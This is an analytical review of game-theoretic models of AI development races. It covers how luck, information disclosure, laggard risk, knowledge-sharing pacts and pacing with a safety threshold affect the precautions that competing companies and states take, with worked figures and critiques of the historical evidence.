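The size of the lead explains much of this. In their model with two companies and public capabilities, a clause that brings the leader to full precautions is worth signing for both companies if donation enmity is at most 1/(1 + Δ/*e*). When their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the limit is 0.63. If the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05, the limit rises to 0.91, so the companies would sign even if they thought the donation almost as bad as a disaster. Without an agreement, the leader in this close race would choose a safety level of only 0.1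 and could expect to gain little from winning.

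## When luck partly decides who wins

In the basic model, the team with the higher score always wins, so a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes almost no precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) keep the rest of the two-team model but let luck affect who wins.

### The contest formula

If one team's score exceeds its rival's by *g*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mg*))

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score gap of 0.2, the team ahead wins about 55 percent of the time at *m* = 1 and 88 percent at *m* = 10. At *m* = 0, each team is equally likely to win. As *m* grows without limit, the higher-scoring team's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, which is its chance in the basic model.

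Decisiveness determines how much a team gains by cutting precautions. If two teams have equal scores and one lowers its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 percent when decisiveness (*m*) is 1, and to 73 percent when it is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works, and high decisiveness when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

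### Precautions in a close race

Suppose two teams have the same capability, know it, and choose the same safety level *s*. If one of them cuts its level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *es* × *m*ε/4. The cut also costs the team ε in the half of races it would have won anyway, or ε/2 on average. Setting gain equal to cost gives

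*s* = 2/(*me*), or 1 if *me* is less than 2

At *e* = 1 and *m* = 5, equally capable teams choose a safety level of 0.4. In the basic model they would choose 0, however small their enmity. When luck partly decides the winner, equally capable teams take every precaution if enmity is at most 2/*m*. If enmity is at most 1/*m*, both teams take every precaution whatever their capabilities, because no cut in safety improves a team's odds of winning enough to be worth the risk.

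When the teams' capabilities differ, the model has no simple formula, but its equations are easy to solve numerically. The next table gives the solution for capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 at *e* = 0.5.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Leader's safety level | Runner-up's safety level | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 65% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 76% | 41% |
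| 20 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 86% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 98% | 46% |
| No luck | 0.60 | 0.30 | 100% | 40% |

The last row is the basic model's Δ/*e*, which the leader's choice approaches as *m* grows. A lot of luck makes this race much safer, but a little makes it more dangerous than no luck. Without luck, the leader wins ties, so it can let the runner-up draw level on score. With luck, a tie gives the leader only an even chance, so it gives up some safety to keep its score higher, staying about 0.09 ahead at *m* = 20. The race also becomes more dangerous because the less careful runner-up sometimes wins. Once luck matters enough, cutting safety brings so little advantage that both teams become careful.

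Emery-Xu and colleagues show how the winner's expected safety depends on the gap between the teams. They fix one team's capability at 0.5 and vary the other's, with public information and *e* = 1 (the value in the caption; the text gives 0.9). Without luck, the winner's safety equals the gap, so it is 0 when the teams are level and 0.5 when they are 0.5 apart. At *m* = 5, the equations give 0.40 and 0.53. A larger lead still makes the race safer, but by less than in the basic model, mainly because luck makes close races safer.

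More decisive races are usually more dangerous when risk is averaged over all possible capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, under no information and private information, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when the better score always wins than when luck decides everything. In their simulations, this risk rises steeply and then falls slightly once *m* passes about 20. At *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, for example, the equations give an average risk of 31 percent at *m* = 4, 47 percent at *m* = 7, 55 percent at *m* = 20, and 49 percent without luck.

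### Publishing capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that publishing capabilities makes a race more dangerous only if the race is decisive. In their simulation at *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when *m* is below 6.

They explain the switch by two opposite effects of disclosure. Teams that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, because the one behind has little chance of winning. Teams that learn they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead, especially when a tiny advantage settles the race. As luck matters more, they argue, teams that know they are close quickly become more careful, because extra speed no longer guarantees a win. Teams that cannot see their rivals' positions respond more slowly. In particular, a weak team keeps taking risks because it never learns that it is too far behind to have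 a chance.

They therefore advise governments to favor disclosure early on, when a field is new and progress uncertain, and secrecy near the end, when small leads decide the outcome. At every level of decisiveness, the race is at least as safe when no competitor knows anyone's capability, including its own, as when each knows only its own.

### Problems with the comparison

The paper's condition for when public information is riskier in a race without luck has, as already mentioned, a cube where the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues lead to a square. At *e* = 0.9 the printed condition requires μ to be above 2.84, so at μ = 1.44 public information ought to be clearly safer, which is hard to square with the claim that it is riskier in decisive races. The cube also appears in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2022 draft, and in the August 2023 preprint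 by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so the journal did not introduce it. With a square, the condition is

μ > ((*e* + 1)<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>2</sup>)/(3*e*)

This version holds only if μ is at least *e* + 1. It does not apply at *e* = 0.9, where the formulas for smaller μ give a crossing point of 1.44, exactly the value in the simulation. Without luck, private and public information are therefore equally risky at that value, at about 49.5 percent.

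A more serious problem affects the switch at *m* = 6. When the capability range μ is almost zero, every team has practically the same capability and knows it, so the three information conditions describe the same race and should give the same safety level. But at *e* = 1 and *m* = 5, the paper's formulas give 0.40 for both no information and public information, and 0.28 for private information.

The difference seems to come from where luck enters the calculation. In the contest formula, luck acts on the teams' scores, while in the derivation for private information it acts on their capabilities, before they give up part of that capability for safety. Stronger teams give up more, so scores are closer together than capabilities, and the effect of luck shrinks in the same proportion. The private-information formula therefore describes a more decisive race than the public-information formula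 does, and so exaggerates the risk of private information.

The next table compares the published private-information figures with a recalculation in which luck acts on scores. The published figures come from the 2022 draft, which lists an enmity of 0.2 for them, but the draft's public-information figures match the equations only when enmity is 0.9.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | No information | Private, as published | Private, recalculated | Public |
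|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 37% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

In the recalculation, private information is safer than public at both *m* = 4 and *m* = 7, so the order does not switch at *m* = 6. The recalculated figures are approximate and unpublished, and they cover only one combination of enmity and capability range. Public information can still be safer in other races, as it is in the basic model when enmity and μ are both low. But the claim that luck by itself makes disclosure safe should not guide policy until someone has rechecked it.

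Disclosure still has both effects. It also lets firms respond to what they see each other do, which can't happen in a model where teams choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see a firm's internal progress.

### Luck in other models

Roussel and colleagues use the same contest formula for two states that either race or pause, with an uncertainty parameter, σ, equal to 1/*m*. Their low-uncertainty figures (σ = 0.1) therefore correspond to *m* = 10. Doubling σ to 0.2 makes pausing much easier. When the states are level and the winner takes everything, a joint pause can hold if a catastrophe is at least 0.8 times as bad as victory is good, down from 1.6 times at σ = 0.1. The threshold at which both states pause even without trusting each other falls from 8.9 times to 2.2 times.

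Here too, speed is worth less when it has less effect on who wins. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, one of the two states always builds superintelligence, so σ represents luck in who wins, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Doubt about whether anyone can win might also make states more willing to pause, but the model does not show this.

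In Gan's model of three AI companies, luck affects who gets the commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time. Halving the sensitivity of these odds to arrival dates lowers the catastrophe risk from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling it raises the risk only to 81 percent, because the companies are then already devoting as much computing power to research as the model allows.

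### The historical cases

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the effect of disclosure depends on decisiveness, but they do not say how decisive any of their four historical races was. The races therefore cannot show whether luck changes the effect of disclosure. They can at most show that the two effects are plausible, and each race has its own difficulties as evidence.

In 1961, the United States learned that it was far ahead in the missile race. According to the model, a leader that discovers such a large lead should relax, but the American arsenal grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965.

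The paper's explanation of Soviet behavior also changed between versions. In the August 2023 preprint, Soviet leaders built slowly because they knew they were ahead. In the journal version, published three months later, they exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the Americans would give up. The model fits either account, so the case is only weak evidence for the model.

The space race fits better, since the United States sped up after learning that a close rival had overtaken it. But the launch of Sputnik was also a public humiliation, which probably made losing seem worse. In the model's terms, enmity may have risen along with information, and higher enmity alone would make a team hurry.

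South Africa's rivals did not know how far its weapons program had advanced, and no race followed. The model assumes that each team knows it is in a race, even when information is private, so it does not cover a program hidden so well that nobody thinks of racing against it. South Africa had another reason for secrecy, since discovery could have led to isolation or retaliation.

The paper uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of weaker states staying out of a race because they know they are far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention two other reasons for staying out. Treaty members gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a state that tried to build a bomb would risk strong international retaliation. They attribute North Korea's decision to build one anyway to high enmity. Unless someone measures enmity independently, the case can hardly count against the model, because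 low enmity could explain any state that stayed out and high enmity any state that did not.

A fifth case, the development of the atomic bomb, bears directly on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Its spending on the project grew to 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944, and Emery-Xu and colleagues write that spending on safety fell relative to spending on speed. They interpret this as a race becoming more decisive and therefore more dangerous.

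The timing fits, but the United States entered the war at about the same time, in December 1941, and so had more to lose from a German victory. Learning that a bomb was feasible is also different from learning that the better-funded team would build it first. A government might spend more simply because the project had become a better investment.

### Measuring decisiveness for AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. One difficulty is that *m* can only be interpreted relative to the safety scale, on which a score gap of 1 equals the delay that full precautions would cause. If that delay is ten months, a team one month ahead wins 73 percent of the time when *m* = 10 and 52.5 percent of the time when *m* = 1. If better testing tools halved the delay, a one-month lead would be twice as large a score gap, and *m* would fall by half even though research was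 no less predictable.

Gan's figure, an increase of about 7.5 percent in the odds per month, corresponds to *m* = 0.75 if full precautions take ten months, and to about 3.6 if they take four years. In the two-team model, both teams would take every precaution at *m* = 0.75. But Gan chose the figure to match an assumed speed of research and did not estimate it from data. It also describes the chance of winning a commercial prize, which a company that arrives second may still win.

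To estimate *m* directly, researchers would need data on the size of the lead and the winner in many similar races, but there will be few races to build the first very powerful AI, perhaps only one. They could use earlier milestones instead. If the company that reached one level of performance first usually reached the next one first too, and did so more often when its lead was large, that would suggest high decisiveness. A company could also keep winning because it had hired better researchers or bought more chips in the meantime, so researchers would have to separate the effect of those additions from the effect of its existing lead. Even a good estimate might not apply to the last stage of the race if that stage required a different kind of discovery.

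The 2022 draft suggests judging how much luck matters by looking at where progress comes from. If teams can build transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computing power and data, the team with more of both is very likely to win, and the race is decisive. If they still need an algorithm that nobody has found, luck matters more. This is a sensible way to compare scenarios, but it does not quantify the role of luck, and both kinds of progress may be necessary. A company with the most chips could be far ahead in scaling known algorithms but have little advantage in finding new ones.

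Another suggestion is to infer decisiveness from how confident the competitors sound about the speed of progress. Their choices in the model depend on what they believe, but public statements are a poor guide even to beliefs, because a company raising money has good reason to sound confident. A company may also be confident that progress will be fast but unsure which company will benefit.

Wrong beliefs about decisiveness can cause harm by themselves. Suppose *m* is 5, but two evenly matched teams with *e* = 1 both believe it is 10. Each chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. Neither team gains an advantage, because both cut safety equally and each still wins half the time. For this reason, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn policymakers against unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress.

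## When the team behind can also cause the disaster

The luck-based version of the basic model gives a weaker team some chance of winning, but in both versions a team's recklessness does harm only if that team wins. In reality, a team that is behind can cause an accident before anyone has won. For example, an American satellite launch failed in December 1957, shortly before the first successful American launch. If every test of a dangerous technology carries some risk, the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's.

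### Shared responsibility for safety

Emery-Xu and colleagues add this possibility to their two-team model with a number γ between 0.5 and 1. The chance that the race ends without a disaster becomes

γ × (winner's safety level) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety level)

At γ = 1 only the winner's precautions count, as in the basic model, and at γ = 0.5 both teams' precautions count equally. Because the formula takes a weighted average of the two teams' precautions, a second dangerous system adds no danger by itself. If both teams choose a precaution level of 0.8, the risk is 20 percent whatever γ is, whereas two independent systems that each failed 20 percent of the time would give a 36 percent chance of at least one failure. The formula may therefore understate the danger of running two risky projects side by side. Risk still rises as γ falls, for two reasons.

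The first is that each team gets less of the benefit of its own caution. At *e* = 1 a losing team gets nothing, so its precautions help it only if it wins, and then only by the fraction γ. When no team knows any capability and luck plays no part, the equilibrium safety level is

*s* = μ(1 − *e*(1 − γ))/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1

With *e* = μ = 1, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 halves the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent. At *e* = 0.1, the same change lowers safety by at most 5 percent, because a losing team still benefits from a rival's safe success. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. States have cut sulfur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, and the researchers attribute the difference to a state keeping more of the benefit of its own sulfur cuts.

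The second reason is that the loser is usually the weaker team, and weaker teams tend to take fewer precautions. In the race between capabilities 0.8 and 0.5, with *e* = 0.5 and decisiveness *m* = 10, the risk is 41 percent when only the winner's precautions count. If γ fell to 0.5 and neither team changed its choice, the risk would rise to 46 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate races with public capabilities at *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, with *m* = 5 and *m* = 10. In both cases, the average risk rises steadily as γ falls from 1 to 0.5. For two equally capable teams, the calculated risk rises from 56 to 76 percent at *m* = 5 and from 78 to 88 percent at *m* = 10. The increase is smaller at *m* = 10 because the risk starts higher. In further simulations, a race with high *m* and low γ becomes extremely dangerous even when enmity is fairly low.

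Very weak teams can be an exception. When teams know only their own capability and enmity is below 1, a team that will probably lose has a new reason to be careful, because its precautions protect the value it gets from a rival's success. Moderately strong teams then become the most reckless.

### Deploying now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies a laggard that can act on its own. Two states race for a military or political advantage, and each decides when to deploy a technology and how much risk to accept in doing so. One of the paper's historical examples is President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a fast response more certain, and Eisenhower knew that it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

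Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In every period, the states choose at the same time whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology. A state at level 2 can deploy version 2, the most powerful it can build, or version 1, which it understands better and can use more safely. A state at level 1 can deploy only version 1, which it understands poorly.

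A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or achieve nothing. If both states deploy, the more powerful version takes effect first, and the other matters only if the first achieves nothing. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides which takes effect first. If the race continues, each state has a fixed chance of gaining a knowledge level before the next period. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win at once without risk.

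The winner gets a utility of 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 after a disaster. Each utility is 1 lower than in the basic model, so enmity (*e*) means the same thing in both models. Stafford and colleagues assume that *e* is below 1.

The next table uses values from one of their examples, in which a state has a 1 percent chance per period of gaining a level.

| State's knowledge | Version deployed | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
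|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| 2 | 1 | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| 2 | 2 | 14% | 11% | 75% |

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard's attempt is more likely to cause a disaster than to win, so it is worth making only if losing is almost as bad as a disaster. Suppose also that the laggard expects to lose if it waits. At *e* = 0.6, an attempt then has a 3 percent chance of gaining 0.6 and an 11 percent chance of losing a further 0.4. The expected gain of 0.018 is smaller than the expected loss of 0.044, so the laggard waits. At *e* = 0.9, the expected gain is 0.027 and the expected loss is only 0.011, so it makes the attempt. A less capable laggard, with a 1 percent chance of winning, would have an expected gain of only 0.009 and would wait even at *e* = 0.9.

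This calculation leaves out the laggard's small chance of catching up. The table below includes it, using the model's full equations and the safest equilibrium in each case.

| Enmity (*e*) | Laggard's chance of winning per attempt | Laggard's choice | Disaster risk, leader one level ahead | Disaster risk, both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3% | Waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
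| 0.6 | 3% | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 1% | Waits | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 3% | Deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

When the laggard waits, catching up slightly raises the risk of disaster or leaves it almost unchanged, because a second state starts to deploy. Catching up makes the race much safer when the laggard gambles, because at level 2 it can deploy version 1 with a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 11 percent, and it has a fair chance of winning that way.

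### When a lead makes the race safer

In the basic model, a larger lead never makes the race more dangerous. When the laggard can also cause the disaster, a larger lead can raise or lower the danger, depending on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result in terms of enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying version 1 ends the race in either victory or disaster. With the disaster probabilities held fixed, a higher chance of ending the race means a more capable laggard.

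A race with a leader is more dangerous than a level race if the product is above a certain threshold, and less dangerous if it is below. If the product is very low, neither state deploys anything until the technology is safe. Even high enmity does not make a lead dangerous if the laggard is too weak to have a real chance of winning, and a capable laggard does not gamble if it finds losing acceptable. In the example where the laggard has a 3 percent chance of winning, the race with a leader becomes the more dangerous one when enmity rises above about 0.79.

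The proof requires that cautious deployment carry little risk, that deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge carry an intermediate risk, and that knowledge grow either slowly enough or quickly enough. Numerical calculations suggest that the pattern holds more generally. Stafford and colleagues also find it when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, although the leader then has one less reason to rush, since it no longer needs to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

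In the main model, a leader far enough ahead can remove the danger. At *e* = 0.9, the risk is 6.8 percent when both states are at level 2, 41 percent when the laggard is one level behind, and zero once the leader reaches level 3. But the zero depends on assuming that the highest level of knowledge is perfectly safe. In a version without this assumption, a large gap is more dangerous than a small one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable.

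The pattern is similar with three states. Having one leader and two laggards is safest when either enmity or the laggards' capability is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, having two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective than helping a desperate laggard catch up or helping the leader pull further ahead. They warn outside countries against treating the result as a general case for either kind of help. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk in the safest equilibrium, whereas changing the gap can raise or lower it. To choose correctly between widening and closing a gap, a government would have to know how badly the laggard wanted to win and how well its current technology worked.

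The model also assumes that a state falling behind weighs these odds correctly. Experiments can test whether people who fall behind actually take more risks.

### Safer technology can raise the risk

In the same model, safety research that makes the most powerful version of a technology less dangerous may lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen a safer version. This is risk compensation, a change in behavior that offsets some or all of a safety improvement, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster.

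Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with a second set of numbers. Version 1 achieves nothing half the time, and version 2 only 5 percent of the time. Each state has a 25 percent chance of gaining a knowledge level each period. Deploying one level below the limit of a state's knowledge carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, while the risk of deploying at the limit varies. Solving their equations for a race that starts with one state ahead gives these overall risks.

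| Chance of disaster when a state deploys at its limit | Overall disaster risk, *e* = 0.3 | Overall disaster risk, *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At *e* = 0.3, states avoid deploying the most powerful version they can when its risk is above about 20 percent. The leader waits, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the safer version. When the risk is below about 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage. Research that lowers the risk of that version from 25 to 10 percent therefore raises the overall risk from 4 to 11 percent. Even if research lowers it to 6 percent, the overall risk stays above 4 percent.

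At *e* = 0.6, the same improvement from 25 to 10 percent lowers the overall risk from 27 to 11 percent. These more hostile states were already deploying the most dangerous version, so making it safer reduces the harm. An improvement from 40 to 25 percent would raise the overall risk, because at 40 percent even these states hold back. Safety research on the most dangerous version reliably helps only when states would deploy that version without the improvement, and more hostile states will do so at higher levels of risk.

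This is consistent with the basic model, in which less burdensome precautions make a race safer, because the research in this example makes the reckless choice more attractive rather than making precautions less burdensome. The same project could do both, and its overall effect would depend on which effect was stronger.

Autonomous weapons are one possible case. Stafford and colleagues write that major military powers have held back from deploying fully autonomous robotic weapons because they fear terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in reliability might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough while a substantial risk remained. Stafford and colleagues sometimes advise waiting to share safety results until the results greatly reduce the risk, or working on the safety of a less powerful version that states could use instead.

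Delay also does harm if some states are already deploying the dangerous version, so this is a weak argument against safety research in general. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a forum post about an online tool for exploring these trade-offs, argues that such research is plausibly extremely important but may not be enough without a strategy for deploying and governing it.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

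If a capable laggard is dangerous, a leader might offer it something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the leader offers knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In this model, also a preliminary draft, the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period a state can do research, which costs 1, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery has a value in every later period. A state that alone has the discovery gets the full value, and if both have it, they split the value equally. At an unpredictable point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the state that makes it and harms the other.

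Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both return to the best they can do without cooperation, which is often a race. The pact reduces accidents because only one state does research and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

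In Stafford and Trager's main example, research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time, and a tenth of discoveries are transformative AI. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period. Transformative AI is worth 1 per period to the winner and −4 to the loser.

| Leader's gap, in discoveries | Would the laggard keep the pact? | Would the leader keep the pact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Race |
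| 2 | Yes | Yes | Pact holds |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking to give up research. At three or more, the leader will probably win anyway, and each discovery it shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 per period, so it stops sharing. The laggard then goes back to research, because ordinary discoveries make it worthwhile here however far behind the laggard is. The deal therefore works only at a gap of two, where the laggard is far enough behind to accept it and close enough for the leader to offer it.

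Higher stakes make this pact easier to keep. If losing the race reduces a team's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, then whatever the gap, the laggard would accept the pact but the leader would not offer it, because it no longer has enough to fear from a race.

The pact does not always need a middle-sized gap. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind stays out of the race with or without a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, even a leader that is very far ahead may keep sharing to prevent the accidents a second researcher would cause. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no gap allows a pact.

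Sharing knowledge can keep a laggard from racing when paying it cash would fail. While a leader pays cash, its lead keeps growing, so it has less and less reason to continue the payments. The laggard can foresee that they will end and may start racing before they do, while it still has a chance of winning. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its promise. For some parameter values, though, only a cash deal holds.

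Stafford and Trager find that a pact can survive without perfect monitoring, though in fewer circumstances. This holds both in a variant where the laggard can do research in secret and in one where the leader can hide its discoveries. They do not test a race in which both kinds of cheating are hidden at once.

Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The early American and Soviet draft barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and offered them little in return. In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of the countries that objected capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the final treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology. This fits a middle-sized gap, since these countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but not close enough to refuse the bargain.

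The comparison is loose, because the leaders already had the weapon and many other countries relied on an ally's nuclear protection. Stafford and Trager also acknowledge studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that uncertainty and unequal resources prevent robust cooperation on new technologies.

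### The same lead in two models

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the leader is just far enough ahead to match its rival's best effort while taking nearly every precaution. In the basic model this lead is about 1, so the leader takes every precaution and there is no disaster. If the two teams were level, a disaster would be certain.

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the closest equivalent is a lead of one knowledge level. With the numbers used earlier, the leader is again careful, deploying version 1 with a 1 percent chance of disaster per attempt. But the laggard also deploys version 1, with an 11 percent chance of disaster per attempt. The overall risk is 41 percent, and the laggard's attempts from behind account for 37 percentage points of it. If the laggard caught up, the risk would fall to 7 percent.

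## When a leader that slows down loses its lead

In the basic model, a leader can use its lead to take precautions and still win. Outside the model, if a leader slows down, its rival may catch up before the danger has passed. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's progress, and the race has no finish line.

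### A race without a finish line

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability rises at that speed. A lead of 0.1 is therefore the progress a firm makes in 0.1 units of time at full speed. The basic model uses different units, in which a lead of 0.1 allows 0.1 of extra safety.

The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains at risk until the threshold catches up. Pacing means moving along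 the threshold at speed *g*.

A firm's profit is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), where α is larger than β. When both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Each firm here chooses only how far to run ahead of safety work, which arrives at its own pace. Unlike in the basic model, firms don't choose a safety level or pay for precautions. Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is, which no real developer does. They care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the losses to everyone else.

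### Three regimes

Fudenberg and Koh focus on equilibria in which firms respond only to the current capabilities and threshold, not to past behavior. They compare a racing pattern, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing pattern. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, the leader chooses its best response to this, and the firms pace together when they are level at the threshold.

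Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The model has two cutoffs.

- **(1 − *g*)(α − β)** is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of both pacing. If the effective hazard is below this, the extra growth is worth the risk even for the two firms together. Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a level start is not.
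- **(1 − *g*)α** is the profit growth a leader loses if it slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing. If the effective hazard is above this, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down even when its rival does not. Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at all times is not.

Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm prefers to pace if the other does too, but will race against a rival that always races. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β, so this middle regime exists only because one firm's progress harms the other.

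*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reports that two chief executives described something similar in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at the World Economic Forum whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Faster safety progress favors pacing. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because it keeps racing firms closer to the threshold. If the hazard rises in proportion to distance and *r* = 3, it has to rise by about 7.5 per unit of distance at *g* = 0.5, and by just under 4.8 at *g* = 0.9, to rule out permanent racing. The required rise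 never drops below 4, however close *g* comes to 1, so firms can still race permanently when safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development.

### A leader at the threshold

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle regime with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold and has a lead of 0.1. Its payoffs below are multiples of its current profit per unit of time.

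If the leader races, its profit grows at a rate of 1. Subtracting this from the discount rate of 3 and adding the hazard of 0.9 gives 2.9, so racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345.

If the leader paces, its rival closes the gap at a speed of 0.5 and draws level after 0.2 units of time. During this period the leader's profit stands still, because its own progress adds 0.5 × 2 to the growth rate and its rival's progress subtracts 1. Profit that stood still forever would be worth 1/3. Once the firms are level and pacing together, profit grows at 0.5 with no risk, which is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4. Discounting over the 0.2 units gives

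(1/3) × (1 − exp(−0.6)) + 0.4 × exp(−0.6) = 0.370

Pacing therefore beats racing if the rival also starts pacing once it catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader goes back to racing when it is caught, having given up its lead for only a short period of safety. The 0.4 in the formula then becomes 0.345, and the total falls to 0.340, slightly less than the leader would get by racing from the start.

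### Why a larger lead can mean less restraint

Fudenberg and Koh work out these payoffs only for a lead of 0.1, but their formulas cover any lead Δ. In this example, pacing with a rival that later joins in is worth

0.333 + 0.067 × exp(−6Δ)

while racing is worth 0.345 whatever the lead.

| Lead (Δ) | Time until the rival catches up | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
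| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Pace |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Pace |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Pace |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Race |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.337 | 0.345 | Race |

The leader is willing to pace only when its lead is below about 0.29. With a lead of 0.2, the two firms can end up pacing together with no risk. With a lead of 0.3, the leader races, and under the rising hazard in this example, the chance of a disaster passes 50 percent after about 0.66 units of time. In the basic model, by contrast, a larger lead makes the leader more careful or leaves its precautions unchanged.

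The results differ because a lead has different benefits in the two models. In the basic model, a lead only helps a team win, and the size of the winning margin doesn't matter, so the leader trades its margin for safety. Here the lead itself increases profit. A lead of 0.1 makes the leader's profit about 10 percent higher than it would be if its rival were level. The leader gradually loses this extra profit as it slows down, and its reward, a safe future alongside an equal, begins only when the lead is gone. The larger the lead, the longer the leader has to wait for that reward.

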